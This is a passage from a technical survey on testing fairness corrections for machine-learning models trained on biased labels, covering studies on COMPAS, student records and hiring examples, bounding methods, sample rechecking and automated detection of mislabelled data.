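One of them calculated this penalty on the training data, and the other on a separate set of people without labels. All the classifiers learned from biased labels. Wick and colleagues measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' rates of positive predictions, and predictive performance by an F1 score averaged over both classes. They repeated everything on ten random datasets or splits.

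With the bias parameter at 0.25, fairer classifiers scored lower on the biased labels and higher on the unbiased ones. As the researchers added more label bias, the fair classifiers outscored the ordinary one by a wider margin on the unbiased labels.

In another experiment, they held label bias at 20% and also made positive cases from the protected group rarer in the training data, but not in the test data. Reweighting and the penalty on the training data then overcorrected in favour of the protected group and became less accurate on both sets of labels. The penalty on unlabelled people kept the groups' rates almost equal because those people were a representative sample of the population. A correction method can therefore overshoot when it takes its target from distorted training data.

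The "unbiased" labels in this comparison may themselves be biased, as Wick and colleagues acknowledge. The COMPAS records come from one Florida county in 2013 and 2014, and treating them as the truth means assuming that the police catch every offender. The experiment is therefore best read as a simulation with realistic features.

### Student records and human guesses

Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, built a dual-label dataset from the records of Portuguese high school students, which include each student's grade in a final exam. They treated passing or failing that exam as the fair label. Every student had sat the exam, teachers usually mark to a fixed scheme, and girls passed only slightly more often than boys.

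For the biased label, they recruited volunteers through social media and survey exchanges. Each volunteer saw eight student profiles, ranked the students and predicted their grades. Each profile had a name that revealed the student's sex and eight details such as study time and alcohol consumption. Some volunteers first saw examples or statistics that suggested boys do worse at school. In a preliminary study, the researchers had swapped the sex on the same profiles and found that volunteers predicted lower grades for some of them when the student was a boy.

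To turn the rankings into labels, the researchers changed the bottom two students in each set of eight to a fail and the top two to a pass. The other students kept their real result. The outcome for 428 girls and 428 boys was:

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Really passed | 361 (84%) | 346 (81%) |
| Pass according to the biased label | 324 (76%) | 248 (58%) |
| Passed, but labelled as a fail | 54 (15% of those who passed) | 105 (30% of those who passed) |
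| Failed, but labelled as a pass | 17 (25% of those who failed) | 7 (9% of those who failed) |

Boys' labels were flipped at twice the rate of girls' labels, but the errors were far from random. Of the 272 students who studied for less than two hours, 94 had passed but were labelled as fails. Among heavy drinkers, the share wrongly failed was slightly higher for girls (37%) than for boys (34%). Much of the bias against boys arose because more boys than girls fitted the stereotype of a bad student.

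Lenders describes a test of four fairness methods on this dataset, each trained on the biased labels and scored against both those labels and the real exam results. One was massaging, and another was exponentiated gradient reduction, which repeatedly retrains a model and changes how much each error counts until the groups' positive rates are close. On the biased labels, both methods seemed to work, because they narrowed the gap between boys and girls with an acceptable loss of accuracy. On the real exam results, the gap was still smaller, but accuracy was lower than with no intervention. Lenders calls this window dressing, because the methods passed more boys without making sure those boys deserved to pass. A method that looks for individuals treated differently from similar people did better, especially with logistic regression.

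The table shows why massaging was bound to work poorly. To close the gap of 76 passes across the whole dataset, it would change 38 boys to a pass and 38 girls to a fail. Only 17 girls had an undeserved pass, so at least 21 of the girls changed to a fail would have deserved to pass. Even with the best choice of labels to change, the number of wrong labels would fall only from 183 to 149, because the volunteers had been too harsh on both sexes and massaging doesn't change the total number of passes.

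The dataset is small. A model's accuracy on the two sets of labels can differ only because of the 183 students whose labels disagree, and a test fold, which is a tenth of the data, contains about 18 of them.

### Ten methods on the same students

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, ran ten fairness methods on the 856 students. They trained small neural networks on the human guesses, varied how strongly each method enforced fairness, and averaged the results over five random splits. Accuracy fell as fairness rose on the biased test labels, which is the usual trade-off, but the two rose together on the real exam results. Methods with a better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the exam results. Defrance and colleagues call the exam results less biased rather than unbiased because some bias probably remains.

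Lenders also found that the biased labels make the wrong methods look better. The two studies differ on whether fairness methods raise accuracy on the exam results. Both used exponentiated gradient reduction, but with different models, and Lenders found that its success depended heavily on the model. Both studies had too few students to resolve the disagreement.

Of the ten methods, label flipping is the most similar to the label correctors in this comparison because it uses the margin of an ensemble's vote, as OBNC does. Defrance and colleagues plot the student results but don't discuss how label flipping compared with the other nine methods, so their general finding may not apply to it. They give exact figures for census data on public health insurance, where they had no second set of labels. When they compared two groups, label flipping reduced the relative gap in true positive rates from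 0.021 to below 0.005 and kept the AUC at 81.2%, the same as with no intervention. When they compared subgroups defined by several characteristics together, it missed their strictest limit on that gap but met a looser one, with an AUC of 80.8%. When they checked several characteristics separately, it met none of their limits. They consider these census labels free of label bias, so the AUC figures show that the method did little damage there but can't show whether it corrects biased labels.

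### A penalty on the disadvantaged group's scores

Legast and colleagues started with education data in which the sexes had similar results, and added a controlled amount of bias against boys or men. Their method needs a numerical score behind each label, such as an exam grade. They changed the score $S$ to

$$S_b = S - \beta_l \cdot A \cdot \text{scale} + N,$$

and then applied the pass mark to the new score. $A$ is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, $\beta_l$ sets the strength of the bias between 0 and 1, and "scale" is half the range of the scores. $N$ is random noise, which affects both groups.

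If grades run from 0 to 20, the scale is 10, and a $\beta_l$ of 0.3 takes three points off every boy's grade. The pass mark is 10, so, leaving the noise aside, a boy with 12 points now fails but a boy with 14 still passes. The wrong labels therefore fall on boys who only just passed. Compared with random flips, this is more like a manager who demands a bit more from women. It also breaks the assumption behind most formulas for scoring on biased labels. At a $\beta_l$ of 0.9, a boy would need 19 points to pass, which is hardly realistic.

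The researchers used four versions of two sources, school records and online courses:

| Dataset | Students | Share of boys or men | Pass rate | Boys' or men's pass rate compared with girls' or women's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 649 | 40.9% | 84.6% | 5.7 points lower |
| StudentBalanced | 532 | 50% | 81.2% | Equal |
| OULADstem | 7,040 | 81.7% | 48.2% | 2.5 points lower |
| OULADsocial | 7,632 | 11.6% | 48.7% | 2.6 points lower |

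The researchers trained three kinds of model at ten levels of bias, with and without eight fairness methods, and scored each model against both the biased and the less biased labels for the same test students. They present the results for random forests, the most accurate and stable of the three, mostly as plots.

On OULADstem, which methods looked good depended on the labels used to test them. Massaging, dropping the sex column, and a method that adjusts predictions to equalise error rates all looked good on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the fair ones. The best methods on the fair labels were two versions of reject option classification, which takes a trained model's least certain predictions and changes them in the disadvantaged group's favour. On the biased labels, these seemed to hurt accuracy and do little for fairness.

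The make-up of OULADstem helps explain this. Suppose both groups have a true pass rate of $\pi$, the disadvantaged group is a share $r$ of the data, and its flip rate is $f$. The overall recorded pass rate is then $\pi(1-rf)$, and massaging brings both groups to that rate instead of to $\pi$. Men make up 82% of OULADstem. If bias cut their recorded pass rate from 50% to 20%, massaging would leave both sexes at about 25%, half the true rate. In OULADsocial, where men are 12% of the students, the same bias would leave both sexes at about 47%. Correctors that bring groups to the overall recorded rate therefore work best when the disadvantaged group is small. Reject option classification does not fix the total number of passes, and when most of the uncertain cases are men, most of its changes turn a fail into a pass.

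The results below show how the methods performed on the fair labels across the datasets. Only reweighing and massaging correct the training labels in the sense used here.

| Method | How it works | Result under label bias |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights people so that group and label are unrelated | Mostly helped, but could lower accuracy when the bias was strong |
| Massaging | Changes borderline labels until the groups' rates match | Narrowed the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps in nearly every case; accuracy rose moderately at best and sometimes fell slightly |
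| Dropping the sensitive attribute | Trains without the sex column | Worked well unless the bias affected most of the data |
| Equalized odds post-processing | Changes some predictions at random to equalise error rates on the biased labels | Often widened the equalized odds gap when the bias was weak; improvements usually cost accuracy |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Gives some people their group's average score | No help, or harmful |
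| Reject option, for demographic parity | Changes uncertain predictions until acceptance rates match | Best at moderate and strong bias; lowered accuracy on StudentBalanced when the bias was weak |
| Reject option, for equal opportunity | The same, but aims for equal true positive rates on the biased labels | Narrowed the gaps or left them alone; mixed results for accuracy |
| Reject option, for average odds | The same, but also counts false positive rates | Similar, but more often failed to produce a model |

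Massaging does better in this table than its result on OULADstem suggests, because the table compares it with an uncorrected model trained on the same biased labels. That model also loses accuracy as the bias grows, so massaging can improve on it and still fall far short of a model trained on fair labels.

Methods that aim for equal acceptance rates had an advantage over those that aim for equal error rates, because label bias distorts error rates. Dropping the sex column worked because the researchers had chosen data in which sex was only weakly related to the true result.

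A tester can't use these findings to pick the best model by choosing the one that scores worst on biased labels, because a model that guesses at random also scores badly. Legast and colleagues looked for a way to infer a model's performance on fair labels from its scores on biased ones, and concluded that their results did not provide one.

Overall accuracy could also hide the damage. In OULADsocial, it barely changed as the bias increased, because the penalty affected fewer than 12% of the students, but the gaps in error rates between men and women grew. The generalized entropy index, which measures how unevenly a model spreads undeserved passes and fails over individuals, always showed more unfairness on the fair labels than on the biased ones.

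In one version of the same experiments, the researchers left the labels alone and removed mostly low-scoring men from the data, as if weaker male candidates had not applied. Massaging, which is meant to correct biased labels, changed correct ones and produced strong bias in the opposite direction, while reweighing did well. A tester therefore has reason to check whether people are missing from a dataset before massaging it.

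### Why accuracy and fairness can rise together

Many researchers hold that fairness reduces accuracy. A fairness rule cannot raise the best accuracy achievable on the labels used for scoring, because it only excludes models that training could otherwise choose. Wick and colleagues do not dispute this, but they argue that the model that scores best on biased labels can still predict the true labels poorly.

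Blum and Stangl work out when training under a fairness rule recovers the best possible classifier. They assume that this classifier accepts the same share of group A and group B and is wrong for a random share $\eta$ of each group. Group A's labels are correct, but each truly positive example in group B is recorded as negative with probability $f$.

Suppose the groups are the same size, the best classifier accepts half of each, $\eta$ is 10% and $f$ is 60%. Among the people in group B whom the best classifier accepts, 90% are truly positive but only 36% have a positive label. A learning algorithm that wants to match the labels does better by rejecting everyone in group B:

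| Rule for group B | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible classifier | 66% | 90% |
| Reject everyone | 80% | 50% |

If a model must have equal true positive rates on the biased labels, it can reject everyone in group B only by also rejecting everyone in group A, where accuracy would fall from 90% to 50%. Because that loses too much accuracy, training produces the best classifier for both groups instead. Across both groups, the requirement lowers accuracy measured on the biased labels from 85% to 78% and raises true accuracy from 70% to 90%.

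Without the rule, training finds the best classifier for group B only if

$$f < \frac{1-2\eta}{2(1-\eta)}.$$

With the rule, and with label bias alone, Blum and Stangl's condition simplifies to

$$r f < \frac{1-2\eta}{2(1-\eta)},$$

where $r$ is group B's share of the data. At an $\eta$ of 10% the right-hand side is 0.44. Ordinary training fails at flip rates above 44%, and training with the rule copes with flip rates up to 89% if the groups are equal in size. A smaller group B is easier to rescue, because the correct labels in group A then carry more weight.

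Equal opportunity works because the best classifier satisfies it even on biased data, as long as the labels are flipped at random. That classifier would fail equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates. Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, but their counterexample removes people from the data. When only labels change, the best classifier still accepts equal shares of both groups, so by the same reasoning demographic parity works under the same condition as equal opportunity. This fits the experiments, where methods that aimed for equal acceptance rates often did well.

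Blum and Stangl prove that reweighting also recovers the best classifier if label bias is the only problem. The weight on group B's recorded positives must raise their share of the group to match group A's. For the 100 women in the hiring example, with 35 recorded acceptances and 65 rejections, that weight is 65/35, or about 1.86.

This method can fail when files are missing. Suppose a quarter of 400 women are qualified, the same share as among the men. The managers reject 50 of the 100 qualified women, and the files of 200 of the 300 unqualified women go missing. That leaves 200 files with 50 acceptances, again a quarter. Reweighting changes nothing, although half of the qualified women have the wrong label.

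All these results assume unlimited data and random flips and errors. The bias in the student guesses, which depended on study habits, and the penalty that hit borderline students both violate the assumption that flips are random. The theory shows how a reversal can happen, but it doesn't predict how large the reversal will be in either dataset.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, offer a different explanation. They assume the labels are right but the features are less informative for one group. In their example, half of each group is qualified. Exam scores average 0 for unqualified people and 4 for qualified people in the privileged group, and 1 and 4 in the other group, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The most accurate cut-offs are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other, which reject 2.3% and 6.7% of qualified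 people. Lowering the second cut-off to 2 equalises these rates, but it raises the share of unqualified people accepted in that group from 6.7% to 15.9%, and the group's overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%.

Dutta and colleagues prove that there is always an ideal distribution of scores for which the fair cut-off is also the most accurate. In this example, the second group's unqualified members centre on 0 in that distribution, like the privileged group's. But the ideal distribution isn't unique, and a proof that one exists is no evidence that the real world resembles it. If the labels are right, the extra acceptances are real mistakes that better labels would not remove. Dutta and colleagues recommend collecting more information instead. They show that a new feature makes a group's qualified and unqualified members easier to tell apart only if it provides information about the label that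 the existing features do not.

Measured accuracy can fall after correction because the test labels are wrong or because the features are weak. Testing against better labels removes only the loss caused by wrong labels.

### Whether the studies assume what they find

Much of this evidence is open to the objection that if researchers build data in which the groups are equally qualified, a method that pushes the groups' rates together must bring the predictions closer to the truth.

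Wick and colleagues reply that equality makes such an improvement possible but does not guarantee it. A random classifier treats the groups equally but is useless. The student data support their point, since boys and girls had nearly equal pass rates, yet massaging made the predictions less accurate as it narrowed the gap.

The objection is stronger when the groups really differ. Wick and colleagues repeated their COMPAS experiment without equalising the groups' rates of reoffending. When label bias was low, the fair classifiers were now less accurate on the unbiased labels than the ordinary classifier. They became more accurate than it only when label bias was large enough.

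A small calculation shows how such a crossover can arise. Suppose half of group A is qualified and its labels are correct, while group B's labels have a flip rate of 20%. A model that copies the labels will wrongly reject a fifth of group B's qualified people. A model that ranks people perfectly but must accept half of each group will reject none of them, but it will have to fill group B's remaining places with unqualified people.

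| Share of group B qualified | Errors in group B, copying the labels | Errors in group B, equal acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 45% | 9% | 5% |
| 35% | 7% | 15% |

Equal rates give the more accurate result as long as more than about 42% of group B is qualified. If 35% were qualified, equal rates would be more accurate only at flip rates above 43%.

Apart from that one run on COMPAS, the studies that scored models on both sets of labels provide little evidence about groups whose true rates differ. Legast and colleagues picked datasets with small differences between the sexes, and left the original Student data out of their comparison of fairness methods because a gap of 5.7 points was too large for their assumption. Lenders and Calders also began with records in which the sexes did about equally well. An employer applying these findings therefore needs some reason to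 think that the groups' true rates are close.

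## Estimating the answer when only biased labels exist

Few datasets have both biased and true labels, and an organisation that wants to test a correction usually has only the labels it started with. It can still estimate how the corrected model would score on the true labels, but every method adds an assumption or costs money. The methods range in cost from adding a few lines of code to paying people to reread old applications.

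### Correcting the test labels as well

A tester who trusts a method to correct the training labels can also use it to correct the test labels. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked how well this works on their nine datasets by scoring each model trained on corrected labels against test labels corrected by the same method, then comparing that score with the model's score on the original test labels.

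| Corrector | AUC, compared with the clean test set | Predictive equality gap, compared with the clean test set |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing labels, self-training, Bayesian entropy | Tended to be too high | Very close, but slightly too small at high noise rates |
| Ordering-based | Slightly too low | Very close |
| Clustering-based | Close under Positive Bias only | Very close |
| Hybrid | Close under both kinds of bias | Very close |

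The AUCs are inflated probably because polishing replaces every test label with the prediction of models that use the same features as the model under test, and such labels are easier to predict than real ones. Self-training and Bayesian entropy correction do the same to the labels they change.

Testing a model on labels made by the same method as its training labels is also circular. In the earlier profile of 100 men and 100 women, 60 of each are qualified, but polishing marks all the men yes and all the women no. A model trained on those labels accepts all the men with this profile and none of the women. If the company polishes the test labels too, the model matches all of them and appears 100% accurate. On the true labels, it is correct for 60 men and 40 women, so its accuracy is 50%. If it also matches the polished labels for every other profile, the equal opportunity and predictive equality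 gaps are both zero, and only the demographic parity gap can reveal a problem.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues scored only the corrected models this way. Their results show how far to trust a single score, but not whether the procedure correctly ranks a corrected model against an uncorrected one. The uncorrected model would be at a disadvantage, because the corrected model learned from the same kind of labels used for grading.

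They suggest correcting the test labels with one or more methods different from the one used on the training labels. This avoids grading a model against its own corrector's mistakes, but two correctors that both rely on the majority pattern will probably make the same mistakes. If correctors with different assumptions change the outcome of the comparison, the tester at least knows that the result depends on those assumptions.

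### Bounding the answer

A tester can suppose that a certain number of labels are wrong and work out the best and worst cases, without guessing which labels those are. Fogliato and colleagues developed this sensitivity analysis for rearrest data. They assume that every recorded positive is correct but some recorded negatives are really positive. To simplify the presentation, they also treat one group's labels as correct.

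Suppose $P$ people in a group have a recorded yes and the model accepts $a$ of them. If another $h$ people are qualified but have a recorded no, the true positive rate $t$ must lie in the range

$$\frac{a}{P+h} \;\le\; t \;\le\; \frac{a+h}{P+h}.$$

At the lower end the model rejects all the hidden positives, and at the upper end it accepts them all.

In a hypothetical test, the hiring company runs both models on 1,000 women, 400 of whom have a recorded yes. The uncorrected model accepts 280 of those 400 (70%), and the corrected model accepts 320 (80%). Each model also accepts more than 100 of the 600 women with a recorded no. The men's labels are correct, and both models accept 80% of qualified men. Measured against the recorded labels, the correction closes a 10-point equal opportunity gap.

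| Assumed flip rate | Hidden qualified women | Women's true positive rate, uncorrected model | Women's true positive rate, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 21 | 0.67 to 0.71 | 0.76 to 0.81 |
| 10% | 44 | 0.63 to 0.73 | 0.72 to 0.82 |
| 20% | 100 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.64 to 0.84 |

At a flip rate of 5%, the corrected model accepts more of the qualified women than the uncorrected model does, no matter which qualified women the managers wrongly rejected. At 10%, the ranges overlap, and the uncorrected model could be better. This becomes possible at a flip rate of about 9%, when the number of wrongly rejected women exceeds 40, which is the corrected model's lead among the women recorded as accepted.

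Comparing the two models' predictions person by person can give a stronger result. The uncorrected model can catch up only through hidden qualified women whom it accepts and the corrected model rejects. The company can count the women with a recorded no who get those two predictions. If there are 25 of them, they are too few to erase the corrected model's lead of 40 at any flip rate, provided the managers accepted no unqualified women. A large gap between women and men may still remain. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected model's rate for women could be as low as 0.64, which is 16 points below the men's.

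Fogliato and colleagues measure label bias as the share of the whole group who are hidden positives, which is smaller than the flip rate. In the version of the COMPAS data that Ceccon and colleagues used, 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. If another 12% had reoffended without being caught, the flip rate would be 0.12/0.51, or about 24%, and the white reoffending rate would equal the recorded Black rate. Even so, for most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between high and low risk, the disparities in COMPAS's error rates would be larger than the measured ones.

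Some of the conclusions change at much lower flip rates. COMPAS appears well calibrated because Black and white defendants with the same score are rearrested about equally often. If 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, a flip rate of about 9%, that could be enough to make COMPAS fail a standard calibration test. At 7%, a flip rate of about 15%, it might fail however the hidden reoffenders were spread over the scores. In another version of the test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make it fail if they all had a score of 8 out of 10.

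Allowing for label bias can also reverse a finding of unfairness. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk tool from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. But the tool could have been well calibrated if 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest.

Because this approach assumes so little, it gives a wide range. COMPAS has a measured AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants. With 5% hidden reoffenders, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76, and with 12% it could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84.

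Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, turned this analysis into software that calculates the bounds for many combinations of fairness score and data problem, using only each person's group, recorded label and prediction. They first reproduced the COMPAS bounds. When they then assumed that errors depend only on group and true label, the range for the false negative rate shrank to a single value. The earlier error-rate formulas rely on this same random-flip assumption, which fails for a model that has learned the pattern of discrimination. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption gives a false sense of security, and advise running the analysis with few assumptions before adding more.

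In models trained on 14 fairness datasets, small amounts of bias could make many fairness scores uninformative. Demographic parity was the most robust measure, and equalized odds was less robust than either error rate alone. On the Adult census data, if up to 5% of labels could be wrong and up to 5% of people could be missing, the worst-case gap for a model trained to satisfy equalized odds reached the largest value possible.

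### Testing whether the assumed bias fits

A tester who assumes a particular kind of bias can check whether that bias could have produced the data. Favier and colleagues work out the conditions under which this is possible. One version assumes that the groups have equal shares of qualified people, and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label.

The recorded acceptances below come from one of their invented datasets, which has 30 people in each row. The other two columns show how many people are qualified in two different histories that satisfy their conditions.

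| Applicants | Recorded yes | Qualified, if managers rejected qualified people | Qualified, if managers accepted unqualified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, bachelor's degree | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Men, master's degree | 20 | 24 | 15 |
| Men, doctorate | 20 | 24 | 15 |
| Women, bachelor's degree | 10 | 15 | 6 |
| Women, master's degree | 10 | 15 | 6 |
| Women, doctorate | 20 | 30 | 18 |
| Total | 90 | 120 | 60 |

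In one history, 60 men and 60 women are qualified, and the managers reject a sixth of the qualified men and a third of the qualified women. In the other, 30 men and 30 women are qualified, and the managers accept them all, along with a third of the unqualified men and a sixth of the unqualified women. Both histories produce the same files. Favier and colleagues show that any true share of qualified people from one third to two thirds fits this dataset.

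The right correction is 30 more acceptances in one case and 30 fewer in the other. Massaging would keep the total at 90, which is wrong for both. The tester can't tell which score to trust, because that depends on the direction of the bias. And if the groups need not be equally qualified, the managers may have made no mistakes, with 50 men and 40 women qualified.

The test can rule out some assumptions. In another of Favier and colleagues' datasets, no man with a bachelor's degree is labeled yes, and every man with a doctorate is. If errors are random among men with the same true label, this pattern is possible only when the men's labels contain no errors. The true share of men who are qualified is then the recorded 71%. The same reasoning puts the women's share between 27% and 41%, so the two groups cannot be equally qualified if the label bias is of this kind.

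The same dataset, however, also fits the assumption that men and women with the same degree are equally qualified. At every level of education, women's recorded acceptance rate is exactly two thirds of men's, the pattern that would result if the managers had rejected a third of the qualified women. Selection bias is even harder to rule out, because Favier and colleagues prove that removing the right people from two equally qualified groups could produce any recorded acceptance rates.

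The check is less decisive on real data. It requires the exact acceptance rate for every combination of features, but even the invented dataset with the clean results has only nine women with doctorates, too few to give an exact rate. The check also assumes that errors depend only on group and true label, so it could give the wrong result if managers penalise career breaks. An assumption that passes the check is still only one of the possible explanations.

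### Rechecking a random sample

To narrow down the possibilities, the company needs evidence from outside its records. It can draw old applications at random and have new reviewers judge them. If the reviewers find $n$ qualified women, and the managers had rejected a share $p$ of them, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 300 rechecked records and a flip rate of 15%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 300), or 0.04. The company can report a flip rate of 15% plus or minus 4 points. To halve the margin, it would need 1,200 rechecked records.

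All 300 records must belong to qualified women, because the flip rate is a share of that group. If the company draws 300 applicants of both sexes and a quarter of them are qualified women, only 75 records count toward the estimate and the margin of error grows to 8 points.

When managers rarely accept unqualified women, it is more efficient to recheck only the women they rejected. Suppose 60% of women have a recorded no, and reviewers recheck 300 of them and find that 50 were qualified. That is 16.7% of the rejected women, plus or minus about 4 points, or 10% of all women. If the 40% who were accepted were all qualified, then 50% of all women were qualified. The estimated flip rate, meaning the share of qualified women who were recorded as a no, is therefore 10/50, or 20%, with a range from about 16% to 24%.

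The company can use the estimate both to set the corrector's target and to choose the relevant row of a table of bounds. It can also score both models directly on a rechecked random sample, which avoids any assumption about how the labels went wrong. Ceccon and colleagues recommend saving scarce high-quality data for this purpose instead of adding it to the training set.

If the company only needs to know which model is more accurate, it can recheck far fewer people. Two models that make the same prediction about someone are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the people they disagree about. In the earlier test set of 2,000, the uncorrected and corrected models differed on 30 people, so rechecking those 30 would show which is more accurate. The reviewers should not see what either model predicted or what the managers decided.

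None of these margins allows for reviewers who share the managers' bias. Suppose the managers rejected 100 of 500 qualified women, a flip rate of 20%:

| New reviewers | Women they judge qualified | Of these, rejected by the managers | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Reject 100 qualified women, independently of the managers | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Reject 60 of the 100 women the managers rejected | 440 | 40 | 9% |
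| Reject the same 100 women | 400 | 0 | 0% |

If the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the managers', the estimated flip rate is still correct, even though the reviewers find too few qualified women. When both groups make the same mistakes, the discrimination goes undetected, and a larger sample only makes the wrong figure look more precise. Close agreement between reviewers and managers may therefore mean that the labels are right or that both groups share the same prejudice. Removing names from the files helps only if the rest of the file doesn't reveal the applicant's sex and the bias isn't against something else, such as a career break.

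### Looking for the wrong labels automatically

Software can suggest which records to recheck, and this may help reviewers find more errors per hour. But these records are not a random sample, so the share of errors among them does not give the flip rate.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, look for training examples that push a model towards mistakes. An influence function estimates how the model's loss on a test example $k$, a measure of how wrong its prediction is, would change if training example $j$ counted slightly more:

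$$I_{jk} \approx -\nabla L_k^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L_j.$$

Here $\nabla L_j$ and $\nabla L_k$ show how the losses on the two examples change as the model's parameters change, and $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss. A positive result means example $j$ makes the prediction for $k$ worse. The researchers average the result over all test examples that the model gets wrong, and treat training examples with high averages as suspect.

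They tried it on handwritten 4s and 9s after relabelling a random 20% of the training 9s as 4s. At one threshold, the method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the right ones. They also tried it on chest X-rays after changing 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. Wrong labels still tended to have higher scores, but they were much harder to separate from right ones. For one misdiagnosed X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels. The researchers suggest that the model may not have fully learned the complex images, and they had calculated $H$ for only its last layer.

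The method starts from the model's mistakes on the test set. Jørgensen and colleagues added errors only to the training labels, but the hiring company's test labels are biased too. Some of the model's apparent mistakes would therefore be correct acceptances of qualified women. The training examples that led to those acceptances would look harmful, even though they may well be correctly labelled women.

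*Confident learning* instead looks for labels that a model confidently contradicts when predicting examples left out of its training. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* adapts this method to outlines in images, including photographs of skin lesions. A test on photographs of faces showed why such an audit is needed. The researchers shrank some of the women's labelled outlines. As they raised the share of distorted outlines from 50% to 75%, the measured gap between women and men fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

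The audit detected moderate bias. When half of the women's outlines were distorted, the estimated error rate in their labels rose from 3.1% to 15.0%, while the men's stayed at about 3%. The audit also correctly identified the outlines as too small. But when the researchers distorted all the women's outlines, the audit's signal weakened, because the model had learned to draw small outlines for women and its outlines no longer differed from the labels. On the skin images, the estimated error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers added any bias, and harder images could explain part of that difference. The researchers recommend expert checks or a verified subset when deciding which group's labels to trust.

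### Profiling the dataset

Ceccon and colleagues propose a *data bias profile*, a short numerical description of a dataset that requires no clean labels. It covers how well the disadvantaged group is represented, how easily the other features reveal group membership, and how strong the signs of label bias are. The measure for label bias, the separation difference, combines AUCs within and across the groups. Write $\mathrm{AUC}_{A,B}$ for the chance that a recorded positive from group A scores above a recorded negative from group B. With B as the disadvantaged group,

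$$SD = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mathrm{AUC}_{A,B} - \mathrm{AUC}_{B,A}) + (\mathrm{AUC}_{A,A} - \mathrm{AUC}_{B,B})\big].$$

The researchers trained an ordinary model on data with added label bias and calculated this measure on held-out data with the same bias. The measure rose with the flip rate on nearly all their datasets, though it barely rose on COMPAS.

The separation difference describes a dataset and is unsuitable for comparing a corrected model with an uncorrected one. In the earlier example with a 20% flip rate in group B, a perfect model has AUCs of 1 within group A and 0.917 within group B. Its cross-group AUCs are 0.917 for $\mathrm{AUC}_{A,B}$ and 1 for $\mathrm{AUC}_{B,A}$. The within-group and cross-group differences cancel, so the separation difference is zero. For the copying model, all four AUCs are 1, so its separation difference is also zero.

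A high value may not mean biased labels either. The profile indicates considerable label bias by marital status in the Adult data, where 44.5% of married people and 6.7% of the others have a recorded income above $50,000. Much of that difference could be real. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that differ, and they give no threshold for too much bias. The profile is better suited to deciding which of several datasets to investigate first.

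### Training for the unobserved labels

In *Fair Learning with Biased Labels*, a poster at an event attached to the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Liou (2026) assumes that the people in the data are a fair sample but that group-dependent errors have corrupted their labels. The exact errors are unknown, so the proposed training method is minimax, meaning that it seeks the model with the best worst-case result. Training minimises a corrected risk, which is the model's error on the recorded labels minus a correction given by an explicit formula, so it needs only the biased data.

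The earlier accuracy formula shows that a model's measured error rate is too high whenever the model is right about more than half of the people with flipped labels, so it makes sense to subtract a correction. A company cannot observe how many of those people the model gets right, so any usable correction has to rely on assumptions about the label errors.

In experiments on partly simulated data, Liou's methods were more accurate and fairer on the unbiased labels than ordinary training without a fairness rule. This is promising, but the unbiased labels came from the simulation, and the hiring company has none. If the company used the corrected risk both to train and to score its models, the scores would depend on the same assumption as the training.

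## Deciding whether discrimination has been reduced

Comparisons on biased test labels tend to have one of four outcomes. Each outcome narrows down what could have happened and suggests a further check, but none proves that discrimination has fallen.

To interpret the result, the tester needs the signed gaps, each group's rates, the number of people each model accepts, and a range of plausible flip rates chosen beforehand. The "flipped share" in the table is the share of all test cases whose recorded label is wrong.

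| Change after correction, on the recorded labels | Likely reading | Check that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the gaps nor accuracy move | The correction did little | Count the labels that changed in each group, then the predictions that changed |
| The demographic parity gap falls, and accuracy falls by about the flipped share | Fits a correct repair, but also fits accepting the wrong people | Blind review of people whose prediction changed |
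| The error-rate gaps fall, and accuracy collapses | The model may simply make as many mistakes in one group as in the other | Each group's error rates and AUC, compared with a rule that treats everybody alike |
| The demographic parity gap falls, and the error-rate gaps grow | A correct repair can look like this, and so can an overcorrection | See which error rate moved, then review the new "false positives" |

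### When the scores barely move

Ordering-based correction had this result in the 2023 comparison by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, despite restoring more labels than any other method. If the corrector changed few labels, its quota or threshold was probably too strict. If it changed many labels but few predictions, the learning algorithm may be insensitive to individual labels, and the test is worth repeating with a decision tree.

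Many predictions may also have changed in ways that cancelled out. Suppose the corrected model accepts ten women whom the uncorrected model rejected, and rejects ten whom it accepted. If all 20 have a recorded label of no, every gap and the accuracy stay the same. Only a review of those 20 women's cases can show whether the exchange was an improvement.

### When the acceptance rates converge

The earlier test set has 1,000 people in each group. Half of each group is qualified, but 100 qualified people in group B are recorded as unqualified. The uncorrected model's predictions match these records. Two corrected models each accept 100 more people from group B, but the additional 100 are not the same people for both models.

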